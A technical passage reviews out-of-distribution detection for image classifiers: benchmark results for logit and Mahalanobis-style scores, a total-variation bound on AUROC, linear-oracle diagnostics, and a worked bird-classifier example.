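For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and use 9,000 test images as the familiar inputs. The near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with the 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR removed. The far sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures and Places. The CIFAR-100 test is the same except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near set. The published figures for both tests are averages over three training runs.

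For ImageNet, the near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which is most of the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The far sets are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. Because the known classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to sort the test sets by meaning, and instead sorted them by how well detectors did on them. Some gap between near and far is therefore built into the ImageNet results. But the sorting doesn't determine which scores have the largest gap.

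Adjustable settings are tuned on held-out images from Tiny ImageNet (for CIFAR) or OpenImage-O (for ImageNet). In the CIFAR tests, the Tiny ImageNet test images come from the same dataset as the tuning images, though from different classes, so CIFAR-100 is a somewhat cleaner near test for a CIFAR-10 model. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, which doesn't change AUROC but makes their FPR95 the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Kim and Yoon set the threshold on familiar images, so the two sets of FPR95 figures aren't comparable.

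### Near sets are usually harder

The table shows average AUROC reported by Zhang and colleagues, with the result for the near sets first in each pair. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as ResNet-18.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
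| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |

The gap is between 2 and 6 points on CIFAR-10 and between 9 and 21 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, MSP and energy do slightly better on the near sets. Kim and Yoon's separate results suggest that this is because a network can give a confident answer to an input that looks nothing like its training images. With a CIFAR-100 network, MSP reaches 82.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 78.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 74.5% on handwritten digits. All the feature-geometry scores in the table do worse on the near sets than on the far sets for all three datasets.

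Progress has also been slower on near classes. ASH, which removes small activations and enlarges the rest before computing the energy, has the highest far AUROC of any method Zhang and colleagues ran on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Compared with MSP, it raises far AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7%, removing about 70% of the shortfall from 100%, but raises near AUROC only from 76.0% to 78.2%, removing about 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near classes has been slower partly because researchers designed and tested most methods on far sets.

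### Where feature geometry loses its lead

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the ranking does change. ViM beats MSP by 7.5 points on the far sets but trails it by 3.9 on the near ones. The nearest-neighbour score goes from 5 points ahead of MSP on the far sets to 5 behind on the near ones. Relative Mahalanobis stays about a point ahead of MSP on both.

On CIFAR-10, the scores are too close to rank with confidence. Against CIFAR-100 alone, Kim and Yoon report 85.7% for Mahalanobis, 86.1% for MSP, 87.2% for both NCI and ViM, 87.7% for Mahalanobis++ and 88.7% for the nearest-neighbour score. Tuning set the weight of NCI's feature-length term to zero, so its result is for the angle score alone. Kim and Yoon report no spread across training runs, but Zhang and colleagues found that the near AUROC of the Mahalanobis score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs, much larger than the 0.4-point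 difference between Mahalanobis and MSP. On Textures, a far set, Mahalanobis leads MSP by 3.9 points and ViM leads MSP by 5.9, so most of that lead disappears on CIFAR-100.

Kim and Yoon also tested ImageNet with two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. Their AUROC figures show how much depends on the network.

| Network | Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
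| ResNet-50 | MSP | 72.2 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 47.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 | 89.7 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis++ | 66.3 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Swin-B | MSP | 71.3 | 78.4 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 81.8 |
| Swin-B | Mahalanobis | 74.6 | 85.1 | 94.6 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| Swin-B | Mahalanobis++ | 75.7 | 86.4 | 95.7 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| ViT-B | MSP | 69.0 | 78.1 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
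| ViT-B | Mahalanobis | 71.4 | 86.4 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| ViT-B | Mahalanobis++ | 72.5 | 87.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 92.8 |

On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ is 16 points ahead of MSP on Textures but 6 points behind on SSB-hard. On the transformers, it leads MSP on SSB-hard by 4.4 points with Swin-B and 3.5 with ViT-B, but these are its smallest leads over MSP among the five test sets. MSP is also a fairly weak baseline. GEN, a logit score that measures how evenly the probability is spread over the top classes, reaches 74.2% on SSB-hard with Swin-B, 1.5 points behind Mahalanobis++.

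NINCO fits this pattern much less well. Mahalanobis++ beats MSP on it with all three networks, and its 9-point lead with ViT-B is larger than on any far set. One possible reason for the difference is contamination, which is common in SSB-hard but not in NINCO. Contamination hurt the Mahalanobis score more than MSP on other test sets, so it may explain some of the lead lost on SSB-hard. It can't explain the general drop from far to near sets, because the three networks' best AUROC on NINCO is well below their best on iNaturalist.

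Logit scores can also do poorly on transformers. On SSB-hard, the maximum logit reaches 72.8% with ResNet-50 but only 65.2% with Swin-B and 64.5% with ViT-B. The claim that logit scores are better for near classes therefore holds for some convolutional networks but may not hold for transformers.

### Far inputs that a distance score accepts

Digits look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the Mahalanobis score detects them poorly. Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 86.6% and an FPR95 of 98.4%, compared with 99.3% and 3.5% for the maximum logit.

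The two Mahalanobis figures can both be true if the digits occupy a narrow band of distances. The AUROC means that a random digit lies further out than a random familiar image 86.6% of the time, yet the threshold accepts nearly every digit. Suppose every digit lay at the same distance, with 13.4% of familiar images beyond it. The AUROC would be 86.6%, but the threshold would accept all the digits because it rejects only the outermost 5% of familiar images.

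ViM shows the same failure, with an FPR95 of 97.4%. Scaling features to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does, lowers the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 to 28.7%, so feature length is probably involved. MahaVar shows a similar reversal on house numbers, with an AUROC of 85.2% compared with 87.7% on CIFAR-100. A tester who skips the easy inputs could miss failures like these.

### Why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are not interchangeable

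Detecting novel images is much harder for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 than for the reverse. MSP reaches 78.5% in the first case and 86.1% in the second. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reported a similar difference in 2017, with an AUROC of 76% to 77% for a CIFAR-100 network and 89% to 90% for a CIFAR-10 one.

Part of the cause lies in the familiar images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points to CIFAR-100's larger number of classes and higher test error, which make the confidences of familiar and novel images more likely to overlap. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, closed-set accuracy is 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100. If $a$ is the accuracy, AUROC splits into

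$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC using only the familiar images that the network classifies correctly and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ uses only the others. Suppose that $A_{\text{right}}$ is 90% and that misclassified images look no more familiar than novel ones, so $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%. AUROC is then 88% for the CIFAR-10 network and 81% for the CIFAR-100 one. These inputs are invented, but they show that accuracy alone could produce a difference about as large as the one observed for MSP.

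The gap also depends on which images are treated as novel. Winkens and colleagues used confusion log probabilities to show that CIFAR-100 includes some classes that are very easy for a CIFAR-10 network to detect as novel, while CIFAR-10 has none as easy for a CIFAR-100 network. Some CIFAR-10 images arguably aren't novel to a CIFAR-100 network at all. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) examined the CIFAR-10 images that a Mahalanobis detector trained on CIFAR-100 scored as most familiar. They included automobiles and trucks that the network placed near buses and streetcars. Changing the score can't fix these errors, because the two datasets label similar vehicles differently. Many vans are in CIFAR-10's "automobile" class but also appear under "bus" in CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10's "truck" class contains vehicles similar to those in CIFAR-100's "pickup truck" class.

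None of this explains why the Mahalanobis score drops from 85.7% to 56.5% while MSP loses fewer than 8 points. Mahalanobis++ scales the same features from the CIFAR-100 network to unit length and reaches 77.0%, which recovers 20 points. Most of the extra loss therefore comes from how the plain score measures distance.

### Which scores win at which distance

Small differences on a few test sets are a poor basis for ranking detection scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare 22 scores on two kinds of network: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. The training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet. They use five random seeds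 and, for VGG-13, three training methods.

They rank the scores within each combination of training set, test set, training method and metric. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than expected from chance. If they do, Conover's test compares every pair of scores, and those not significantly different from the top-ranked score, or from one another, form a "top clique". The two metrics measure how much error remains as the system answers more of its inputs. The OOD comparisons exclude misclassified familiar images, which removes the effect of closed-set errors described above.

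| Distance of novel set | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No clear family; includes reconstruction error, ViM, maximum logit and Mahalanobis++ |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM is the cosine between a feature and the closest weight vector. fDBD measures how far the feature lies from the decision boundaries, relative to its distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a term based on similar training features. Reconstruction error is similar to the residual, and its kernel version allows the main subspace to curve. pNML estimates how much the prediction would change if the network were also trained on the test image with each possible label.

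For VGG-13, this is the clearest evidence that the ranking changes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change to feature length. Because logits grow with feature length, a far input with an unusually long feature can get a large logit even when the feature aligns poorly with the class's weight vector. If the weight vector has length 1, a feature of length 1 at a cosine of 0.99 and a feature of length 2.2 at a cosine of 0.45 both produce a logit of 0.99. CTM ignores length, so it can tell them apart. Near inputs tend to have features of ordinary length, so they don't expose this weakness. This explanation accounts for the decline of logit scores on far sets better than for their success on near ones, and the paper describes its mechanistic explanations as exploratory.

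The ranking's near group has no held-out relatives of the training classes, and its pairwise tests aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. A correction could only enlarge the cliques, so scores in a top clique would stay there, but a score outside one may be just as good. Mahalanobis++ is rarely in a top clique on these small datasets, although it beats the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of VGG-13 comparisons. Across 47 ImageNet networks, it is the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score.

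### From a score to a number of alarms

AUROC doesn't show how many novel images a detector catches in use. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of about 64%, meaning that it accepts about 64% of novel images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are novel, the detector catches about 36 of them and raises about 495 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are correct.

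In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is novel and $F$ is the FPR95, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F)+0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Even if a detector caught all 100 novel images, only 17% of its alarms would be right, because the threshold would still produce 495 false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were novel, the Mahalanobis detector would catch about 356 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms would be right. The owner of a bird classifier therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often unlisted species turn up.

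The table applies the formula to Kim and Yoon's results, again with 100 novel images among 10,000.

| Network | Novel images | Score | Caught out of 100 | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Digits | Maximum logit | 96 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit | 46 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 36 | 7% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Textures | Mahalanobis++ | 92 | 16% |
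| ImageNet ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | Mahalanobis++ | 14 | 3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 2 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet Swin-B | SSB-hard | Mahalanobis++ | 26 | 5% |

On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit catches 10 more novel images than the Mahalanobis score, even though its AUROC is lower (84.9% against 85.7%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that would reject half of the familiar images. On SSB-hard, the plain Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 catches fewer than 5 of the 100 novel images, which is worse than chance, since flagging 5% of all images at random would catch 5.

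## When novel classes produce the same features as known ones

On SSB-hard, the best detector in the last table caught 26 of 100 novel images. A detector can miss this many because its score makes poor use of good features, or because the features don't contain the difference between the novel class and a known one. In the second case, changing the score won't help.

### What a classifier has no need to learn

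Training rewards a classifier only for telling its training classes apart. Suppose a sparrow is the only bird in the training classes with a streaked breast, and a bunting outside those classes has the same breast but a thicker bill. The network can classify every training photograph correctly without encoding bill thickness, so it may produce the same features for sparrows and buntings.

The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss $L$ makes this more precise. With $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others,

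$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,w_c .$$

The coefficients sum to zero, so the gradient lies in the space spanned by differences between weight vectors, which has at most $C-1$ dimensions. With three classes, the gradient is confined to a plane, even if the feature has 512 coordinates. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) lists this lack of gradient in other directions among the reasons why features concentrate on the information needed to predict the labels. Those other directions may still encode the bill, because they share earlier layers with the useful directions, but the loss does not reward this.

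In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for an idealised kind of training. They assume that training minimises $I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$, where $I$ is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), $x$ is the image, $z$ its representation, $y$ the label and $\beta$ a constant. They also assume that the image splits into two independent parts. The first determines the class among the training images. The second, such as the fact that every image is an X-ray, gives no information about the class. Keeping information about this second part increases $I(x;z)$ without changing $I(z;y)$, so the best representation discards it completely.

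Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize extra information, and according to the paper, full compression may not happen in practice. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some information loss, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular network has lost.

### The limit on any score

Let $P$ be the distribution of features from ID classes and $Q$ the distribution of features from novel classes. Their total variation distance $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same region of feature space. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

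A score with a threshold accepts some region $A$. It therefore accepts a share $P(A)$ of ID inputs and a share $Q(A)$ of novel ones, and by the definition of $t$,

$$P(A)\le \min\{Q(A)+t,\;1\}.$$

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots $P(A)$ against $Q(A)$ as the threshold moves. Writing $u$ for $Q(A)$ and integrating the right-hand side gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-t}(u+t)\,du+\int_{1-t}^{1}1\,du=\frac12+t-\frac{t^2}{2}.$$

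If $t=0.3$, no score computed from the features can have an AUROC above 75.5%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same derivation to detecting machine-written text and credits the bound to earlier work by Sadasivan and colleagues. The inequality also limits FPR95, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept at least $0.95-t$ of the novel ones, which is 65% when $t=0.3$.

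For most pairs of distributions, even the best score falls short of the AUROC bound. A score reaches it only if a share $1-t$ of the two distributions coincides exactly and the remainders don't overlap. For two Gaussian distributions of the same shape with $t=0.3$, the best possible AUROC is about 71%.

The same limit applies to scores computed from the logits. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank company shares, applies the data-processing inequality, a general result that passing data through a fixed function can never increase $t$. The logits are a fixed function of the feature, so if sparrows and buntings have identical feature distributions, MSP, maximum logit and energy will have an AUROC of exactly 50%, as will the Mahalanobis score. A birdwatcher can tell the photographs apart, so in this case the network discards the difference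 when it computes the features from the photographs.

The limit applies to single images. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that several samples from the same source are easier to identify than one, as long as $t$ is above zero. In the Gaussian example, five independent photographs of one species would raise the best AUROC from 71% to 89%. Five frames of the same bird on the same branch would help much less because they are not independent.

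### Cats, dogs and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set up a small experiment in which this kind of loss is likely. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then used dogs as the novel class. On a plot of the two leading principal components of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. In a second experiment, they trained LeNet-5, a much smaller network, to separate automobiles from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

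The plot covers only two of the feature's 512 dimensions, so the dogs may differ from the cats in some of the others. And complete overlap with the cats wouldn't force every score down to 50%. Suppose dogs and cats had identical features and the three known classes were equally common. A detector that treated everything in the cat region as suspicious would rank dogs below all airplanes and trucks and tie them with cats. Its AUROC would be

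$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=83\%,$$

although it couldn't tell a single dog from a cat. The Mahalanobis score has no reason to distrust the cat region, so it would score 50%, close to what Li and colleagues observed.

The bound is therefore most informative when $P$ covers only the known class that the novel one resembles. If $P$ covered only cats, $t$ would be zero and the bound 50%, but with all three known classes included, $t$ would be 2/3 and the bound would rise to 94%.

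### Measuring the overlap with an oracle

Nobody knows $t$ for a real network, and it's hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. As a substitute, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate features of ID images from features of novel images, and measure its AUROC on held-out features. A real detector is trained without novel images, so the oracle should do at least as well as any real detector. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% the irreducible error.

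The first tests used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The novel sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from the full ImageNet database whose classes don't overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known ones. On the more difficult sets, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate novel images from known ones.

Across twelve models of different sizes and training methods, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly as the models grew. The error was still more than 5% with the largest model, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images using the DINOv2 method.

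Li and colleagues show the oracle's scores only as plots, but they give FPR95 figures for logit scores. The table lists six of their models.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80% | 80% | 67% | 58% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
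| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 69% | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Using DINOv2 instead of ResNet-18 roughly halves the maximum logit's error on ImageNet-OOD, but the threshold still accepts 45% of the novel images. Missing information can't explain all of these mistakes, because the best of six standard scores stayed below the oracle there for the twelve models. Li and colleagues found that using the novel images to choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis score closes much of the gap.

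### Whether the oracle is a ceiling

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the oracle's error. By rearranging the bound, a measured AUROC of $a$ proves that

$$t\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-a)}.$$

An oracle at 95% therefore shows that $t$ is at least 0.68, but $t$ could be much higher, because the oracle is linear and a linear classifier misses some obvious differences. Suppose that along one direction the sparrows have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel birds have the same spread but half of them centre on 3 and half on −3. A linear oracle that uses this direction gets 50%, while a score based on distance from the sparrow mean gets 97%. A detector with no access to novel images can thus score higher than the oracle, which is meant to be an upper limit on its performance. Li and colleagues more accurately describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance.

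An oracle can also score too high. Balachandran (*Decodable but Not Detectable*, 2026) trained similar oracles on several networks and compared them with the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. The image networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on CIFAR for three epochs. The last row is for a language model trained to sort newsgroup posts, with posts about Mac hardware excluded from the training data.

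| Network | Training classes | Novel inputs | Linear oracle | Best ID-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 100% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup topics | Mac hardware posts | 91% | 57% |

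STL-10 is a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. An oracle that separates the two sets perfectly can't be using unfamiliar classes to identify most of the STL-10 images. It presumably detects differences in how the two sets were made, such as sharpness after resizing. The same could be true, to a lesser extent, whenever the novel images come from a different source than the training images.

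In the first row, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores fall at least 36.5 points short of perfect separation, but the oracle falls only 4.7 short. Most of the scores' shortfall therefore comes from information that the features contain but the scores don't use. Balachandran calls such a signal "decodable but not detectable", and proves for Gaussian features that a score fitted only to ID data can't select the direction in which the novel class differs.

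Using an independent measure of distance, Balachandran found almost no correlation (−0.035) between this gap and how far novel inputs are from the training data. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of −0.79 and claimed that the gap widens as novel inputs get closer to the training data. Balachandran withdrew that claim because the earlier measure of distance was itself a detection score.

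### What earlier layers still contain

The data-processing inequality also means that each layer contains at least as much information about the novel class as the layers computed from it. An earlier layer may therefore retain information about the bunting's bill that the last layer has lost.

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed an energy score from each layer's activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then used the test labels to pick the best layer for each novel set, which no real detector could do.

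| Novel set | Energy of the logits | Best hidden layer, chosen with the answers | All layers, combined without the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Average of far sets | 91.2% | 96.0% | 89.0% |

The last column applies a nearest-neighbour score to the list of layer energies, which worked best of three ways to combine them. Even with the answers, AUROC rises by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100, while for digits it rises from 94.3% to 99.9%.

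Results are similar for large pretrained models. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) scored individual layers in seven families of vision model and found that a single earlier layer gave small, inconsistent gains over the last layer. Averaging the scores of a few well-chosen layers helped CLIP, and for one version it cut the mean FPR95 over four novel sets from 42% to 31%. It made little difference to transformers trained on labels.

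Neither experiment measures how much information the earlier layers hold. Guglielmo and Masana reduce a whole layer to one number, and Meza De la Jara and colleagues pass each earlier layer through a final step designed for the last. Earlier layers can look much better when researchers train a new classifier on them. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) did this for six datasets and generally found more usable information in earlier layers than in the last one. It tested how well the classifiers recognized known classes under changed conditions, so the result may not carry over to novel classes. For a bird classifier, the more direct test is to train the oracle on several layers and check whether its score for buntings rises.

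### What broad pretraining can supply

A network trained on more varied images is more likely to encode features such as bills. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that those pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-21K includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD, so these models had already learned to recognise the supposedly novel classes, which is much easier than handling a class nobody anticipated. The effect isn't universal, since *In or Out?* found no such benefit on NINCO.

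Broad pretraining helps less in specialised fields. Yang, Kar and colleagues used datasets of subjects such as butterflies, satellite images and leaf diseases, withheld a third of the classes from each, and trained on the rest. They repeated this with five random choices of withheld classes. Averaged over ten datasets, a nearest-neighbour score on unmodified DINOv2 features detected the withheld classes with an AUROC of 65.1%, while the Mahalanobis score on networks trained for each dataset reached 75.9% to 78.9%. DINOv2 features did better on images from unrelated datasets, reaching 99.6% compared with 87.6% to 94.4% for the networks trained for each dataset.

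General features separated satellite images from digits very well but were poor at separating a withheld type of land from the others. They may still have contained the information needed for the second task, but the nearest-neighbour score may not have used it. Training on the specialised dataset won't necessarily produce features that are good at both tasks, because it can erase what the model learned in pretraining. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that when a DINOv2 model is trained further on data from one field, its features vary in fewer and fewer directions and FPR95 rises overall.

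### Are supervised classifiers answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude from these failures that neither feature-geometry scores nor logit scores test whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-geometry score measures how far the input's features lie from the training features, and a logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores, enlarging the models or combining the two kinds of score won't fix this.

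Li and colleagues' case against logit scores doesn't depend on lost features. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so the classifier is rightly uncertain about the label even though the image is familiar. When they used only these photographs as the ID set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Logit scores also failed in the opposite way, doing no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures because the classifiers were as confident about stripes as about known objects.

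An accurate model of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Ideally a detector would rank inputs by $q/p$, the ratio of their density under the novel data to their density under the ID data, but a model of the ID data supplies only $p$. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 86%. A deliberately wrong model, with its mean far below zero, gives 92% because it assigns higher novelty scores to larger values. But if the novel inputs had mean −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 8%. Which model of the ID data works best therefore depends on novel data that the tester doesn't have.

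Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but any such estimate requires an assumption about $q$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier analysis of methods that train on stand-in novel images, relates these methods to a classifier that separates ID from novel inputs. In the ideal case, that classifier outputs $p/(p+q)$, the probability that an input is ID rather than one of the stand-ins. Li and colleagues themselves find that adding an "unknown" class works only when its examples resemble the novel inputs met later.

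Others accept much of the diagnosis but propose different responses. Balachandran treats the gap between oracle and detector as another instance of the same problem, and corrects the test procedure without proposing a new detector. Yang, Kar and colleagues want researchers to look for better features instead of better scores. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, another position paper, proposes using the detectors as checks on a running system and no longer judging them by how well they recognise new classes.

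Li and colleagues show that a classifier trained only on known classes comes with no guarantee about novel ones, but not that detection will fail in a given case. The ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 97% on CIFAR-100 with a score that, by their account, measures the wrong thing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 models and found that performance depended strongly on the combination of method and training strategy. The owner of a bird classifier therefore has to measure how severe the problem is in that classifier.

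### Running the test on a bird classifier

The oracle is most useful for this kind of diagnosis. It requires photographs of a few unlisted species, which the test set already contains, but the network doesn't have to be retrained.

The tester should train a separate oracle for each unlisted species against its closest listed relative, which is already known from the similarity grades. Testing against all the listed species together can hide a complete overlap with one of them. Suppose an unlisted bunting had exactly the same features as a sparrow, one of 150 listed species. An oracle could treat every sparrow as a bunting and still reach an AUROC of 99.7% against all the listed birds. Its FPR95 could be zero, since rejecting every sparrow would remove under 1% of the ID photographs.

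The network must not have trained on the listed photographs, because networks usually produce tighter clusters for training images than for new ones, and an oracle could exploit that difference. All photographs of the same bird should go into either the oracle's training set or its test set. The oracle also needs a fair number of images. With 50 test photographs of each species, the uncertainty on an AUROC near 50% is about 11 points either way, so a score near 50% doesn't rule out a modest signal. If the score is still rising as the tester adds training photographs, it isn't yet an estimate of what the features contain.

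Two checks test for the oracle's known faults. The first is to train a small nonlinear classifier on the same features and see whether it finds differences that the linear one misses. The second applies if the unlisted birds come from a different source. The tester can collect photographs of listed sparrows from that source and train the oracle to separate them from the original sparrow photographs. A high score means that the oracle can recognise the source, so it may be separating buntings from sparrows largely by source rather than by species.

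| Oracle | Detector | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50%, also with a nonlinear classifier | Near 50% | The features hardly distinguish the two species; try another layer or another network |
| High | Much lower | The features contain a difference that the score doesn't use |
| High | Nearly as high | A better score has little left to gain |
| Near 100% | Near or below 50% | Check whether the "novel" species was in the training data |
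| Lower than the detector | Any | The oracle is too simple or has too few images |

The fourth row comes from a mistake that Balachandran found in a test of document classifiers. The model had been trained on memos, the class chosen as novel, and the detector had been fitted to data that included them. The oracle scored 100% and the detector 32.6%. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 91.1%. Balachandran used this pattern to create a rule that flags a test as contaminated if the oracle scores at least 95% and the best ID-only score is below 65%. The rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and one of 32 clean ones. The clean test it flagged was the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, so the rule can mistake a very hard test for a contaminated one.

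A close relative will most likely give an intermediate result. If the oracle reaches 80% for buntings against sparrows and the Mahalanobis score reaches 60%, a better score on the same features might gain up to 20 points, and any further gain would probably require different features. That estimate applies only to buntings. The features may still separate an unlisted warbler from its listed relatives, because the network had to learn how the listed warblers differ from one another.

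## When the informative directions are drowned out

A distance score can miss a novel class even when a network's features clearly distinguish it from the known ones. This happened with the ResNet-50 that Balachandran trained on CIFAR-100, where a linear oracle did far better than either distance score. Such a gap often arises because the classes differ in a few directions of feature space, while the distance sums over all of them. The other directions add random variation, which can hide the difference when there are hundreds of dimensions.

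### Mahalanobis distance as a sum

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $D$ eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$, one for each feature dimension. They are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$, with the largest first. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$, so the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$ is

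$$\text{MD}_c(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\big(v_i^\top(h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the squared displacement in one direction divided by the variance $\lambda_i$ in that direction. Over the training images, every term averages exactly 1 when measured from the image's own class mean, whether $\lambda_i$ is 10 or 0.0001. A direction that separates warblers from sparrows therefore gets the same weight as one that reflects a trivial lighting detail. In Euclidean distance, by contrast, a direction with tiny variance adds almost nothing.

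### How quickly the signal fades

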